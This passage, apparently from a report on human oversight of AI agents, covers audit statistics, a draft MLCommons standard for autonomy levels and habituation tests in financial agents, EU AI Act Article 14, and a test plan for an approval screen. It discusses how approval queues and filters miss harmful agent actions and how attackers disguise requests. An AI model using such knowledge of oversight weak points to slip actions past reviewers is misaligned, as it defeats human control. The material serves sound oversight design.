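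Test cases cover only the harms the company thought of. To find others, someone should audit a random sample of approved requests and of actions the filter allowed without review. The auditor should not know what the reviewer decided or what happened afterwards. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rechecking the old mammogram knows about the later cancer.

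Random audits are weak evidence when harm is rare. If an audit of n items finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% interval). Suppose the company audits 300 of the 9,000 actions that the filter allows each day and finds no harm. The rate could still be 1%, or 90 harmful actions a day instead of the assumed two. At the assumed rate, the company would have to audit about 13,500 actions to find three harmful ones on average. It is more efficient to sample irreversible actions more heavily, correcting for that in the estimate, and to send known harmful actions through the filter.

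The company also has to decide in advance what result will make it act. With 400 test cases a month and a catch rate of 80% at release, it could decide to act if the monthly rate falls below 75%. If nothing has changed, that would happen by chance in less than one month in a hundred. If the true rate has dropped back to 70%, a single month's result would fall below 75% about 98% of the time.

### A proposed standard for financial agents

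*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks include this kind of evidence when they describe their agents. The paper is an autumn 2026 working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each agent in use would have a profile stating how independently it works, where it is used, which actions it can take and which controls apply.

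The draft defines five levels of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. A bank can't claim T2 just because its software asks for approval. If the logs show that people accept requests by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

The evidence for T2 includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also includes habituation tests, in which the bank sends reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals and blocks them before they take effect.

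The habituation tests are the strongest part of the proposal because they have right answers. The log measures have the weaknesses described above. A careful reviewer of an excellent agent would seldom edit or reject anything, so a bank could lose its T2 status because its agent had improved. A bank could also improve its figures by telling reviewers to wait before they click. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need field testing and that reviewers need protection from being punished for their scores. They also leave open whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

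A profile can become invalid when the model, tools or controls change, and in the draft's two worked examples it lasts at most a month. It makes sense to treat an approval screen's test results with the same caution, because an updated agent may make mistakes that the old test cases don't cover.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

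As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply, because an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The timeline also reports that most of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance are unfinished.

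Many approval queues will fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. An agent that pays a company's suppliers is probably not high-risk, while one that assesses asylum applications probably is. Where the article applies, it sets no minimum catch rate and no method for measuring one.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see two problems with the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, whose own duty is to assign competent people. It is also hard to enforce, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Seeded cases help with enforcement because they have known answers. Awareness alone may do little to reduce the bias, since mild warnings about fallible advice made no measurable difference in the mammogram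 experiments described earlier.

### A test plan for the running example

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new screen raise the catch rate from 70% to 80% at an acceptable cost? |
| People | Both reviewers, who know that the queue contains tests but not which requests they are |
| Screens | Current and new, drawn at random for each sitting |
| Test cases | 293 scenarios, each seen once by each reviewer, on different screens and several days apart |
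| Length | 20 test cases a day for 30 working days, in sittings of at least 100 requests |
| Main outcome | Catch rate, with severe cases also reported separately |
| Limits on cost | False denials rise by no more than one percentage point, and mean decision time by no more than 10 seconds |
| Minimum standard | The new screen catches at least as many of the severe cases as the current one |
| Other checks | Delay, what reviewers can say about the action, and a drill to confirm that the stop button leaves the agent in a safe state |
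| Analysis | Once, at the end, allowing for reviewer and scenario |
| After release | 400 test cases a month, monthly audits of approvals and of actions the filter allowed, and the old screen in a tenth of sittings |
| Trigger | If the monthly catch rate falls below 75%, add a second reviewer for irreversible actions until someone finds the cause |
| Retest | After a new model, a new tool or a change of reviewers |

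If the screen achieves the full gain, reviewers would catch 1.8 more harmful actions a day. If it also reaches both cost limits, false denials and extra reading would cost about $245 a day at the earlier prices, or $136 for each extra catch. Writing the 293 scenarios would take about 49 hours at ten minutes each.

The screen could pass this test and still let serious harm through, because the scenarios may be easier than real attacks, in which the attacker tries to make a request look ordinary. Screeners at the European airport described earlier caught 88% of projected threats, but in an undercover operation mentioned by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, airport staff caught less than 30% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The two figures come from different tests, but they are a reason to have someone outside the team try to get a harmful request past the reviewers.

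Reviewers' scores can also improve without their judgment improving. If they fear a penalty for missing a test, they may deny anything unusual, which should push false denials over the limit. They may also learn to recognize how the company writes its tests, so the catch rate on cases from a new author is worth checking separately.

Finally, the test measures only how reviewers handle the requests that reach them. If the filter forwards 18 of the day's 20 harmful requests and reviewers catch 80% of those, they stop about 14. If an update made the filter forward only 10, reviewers would stop 8, and their catch rate on the test cases would still be 80%.
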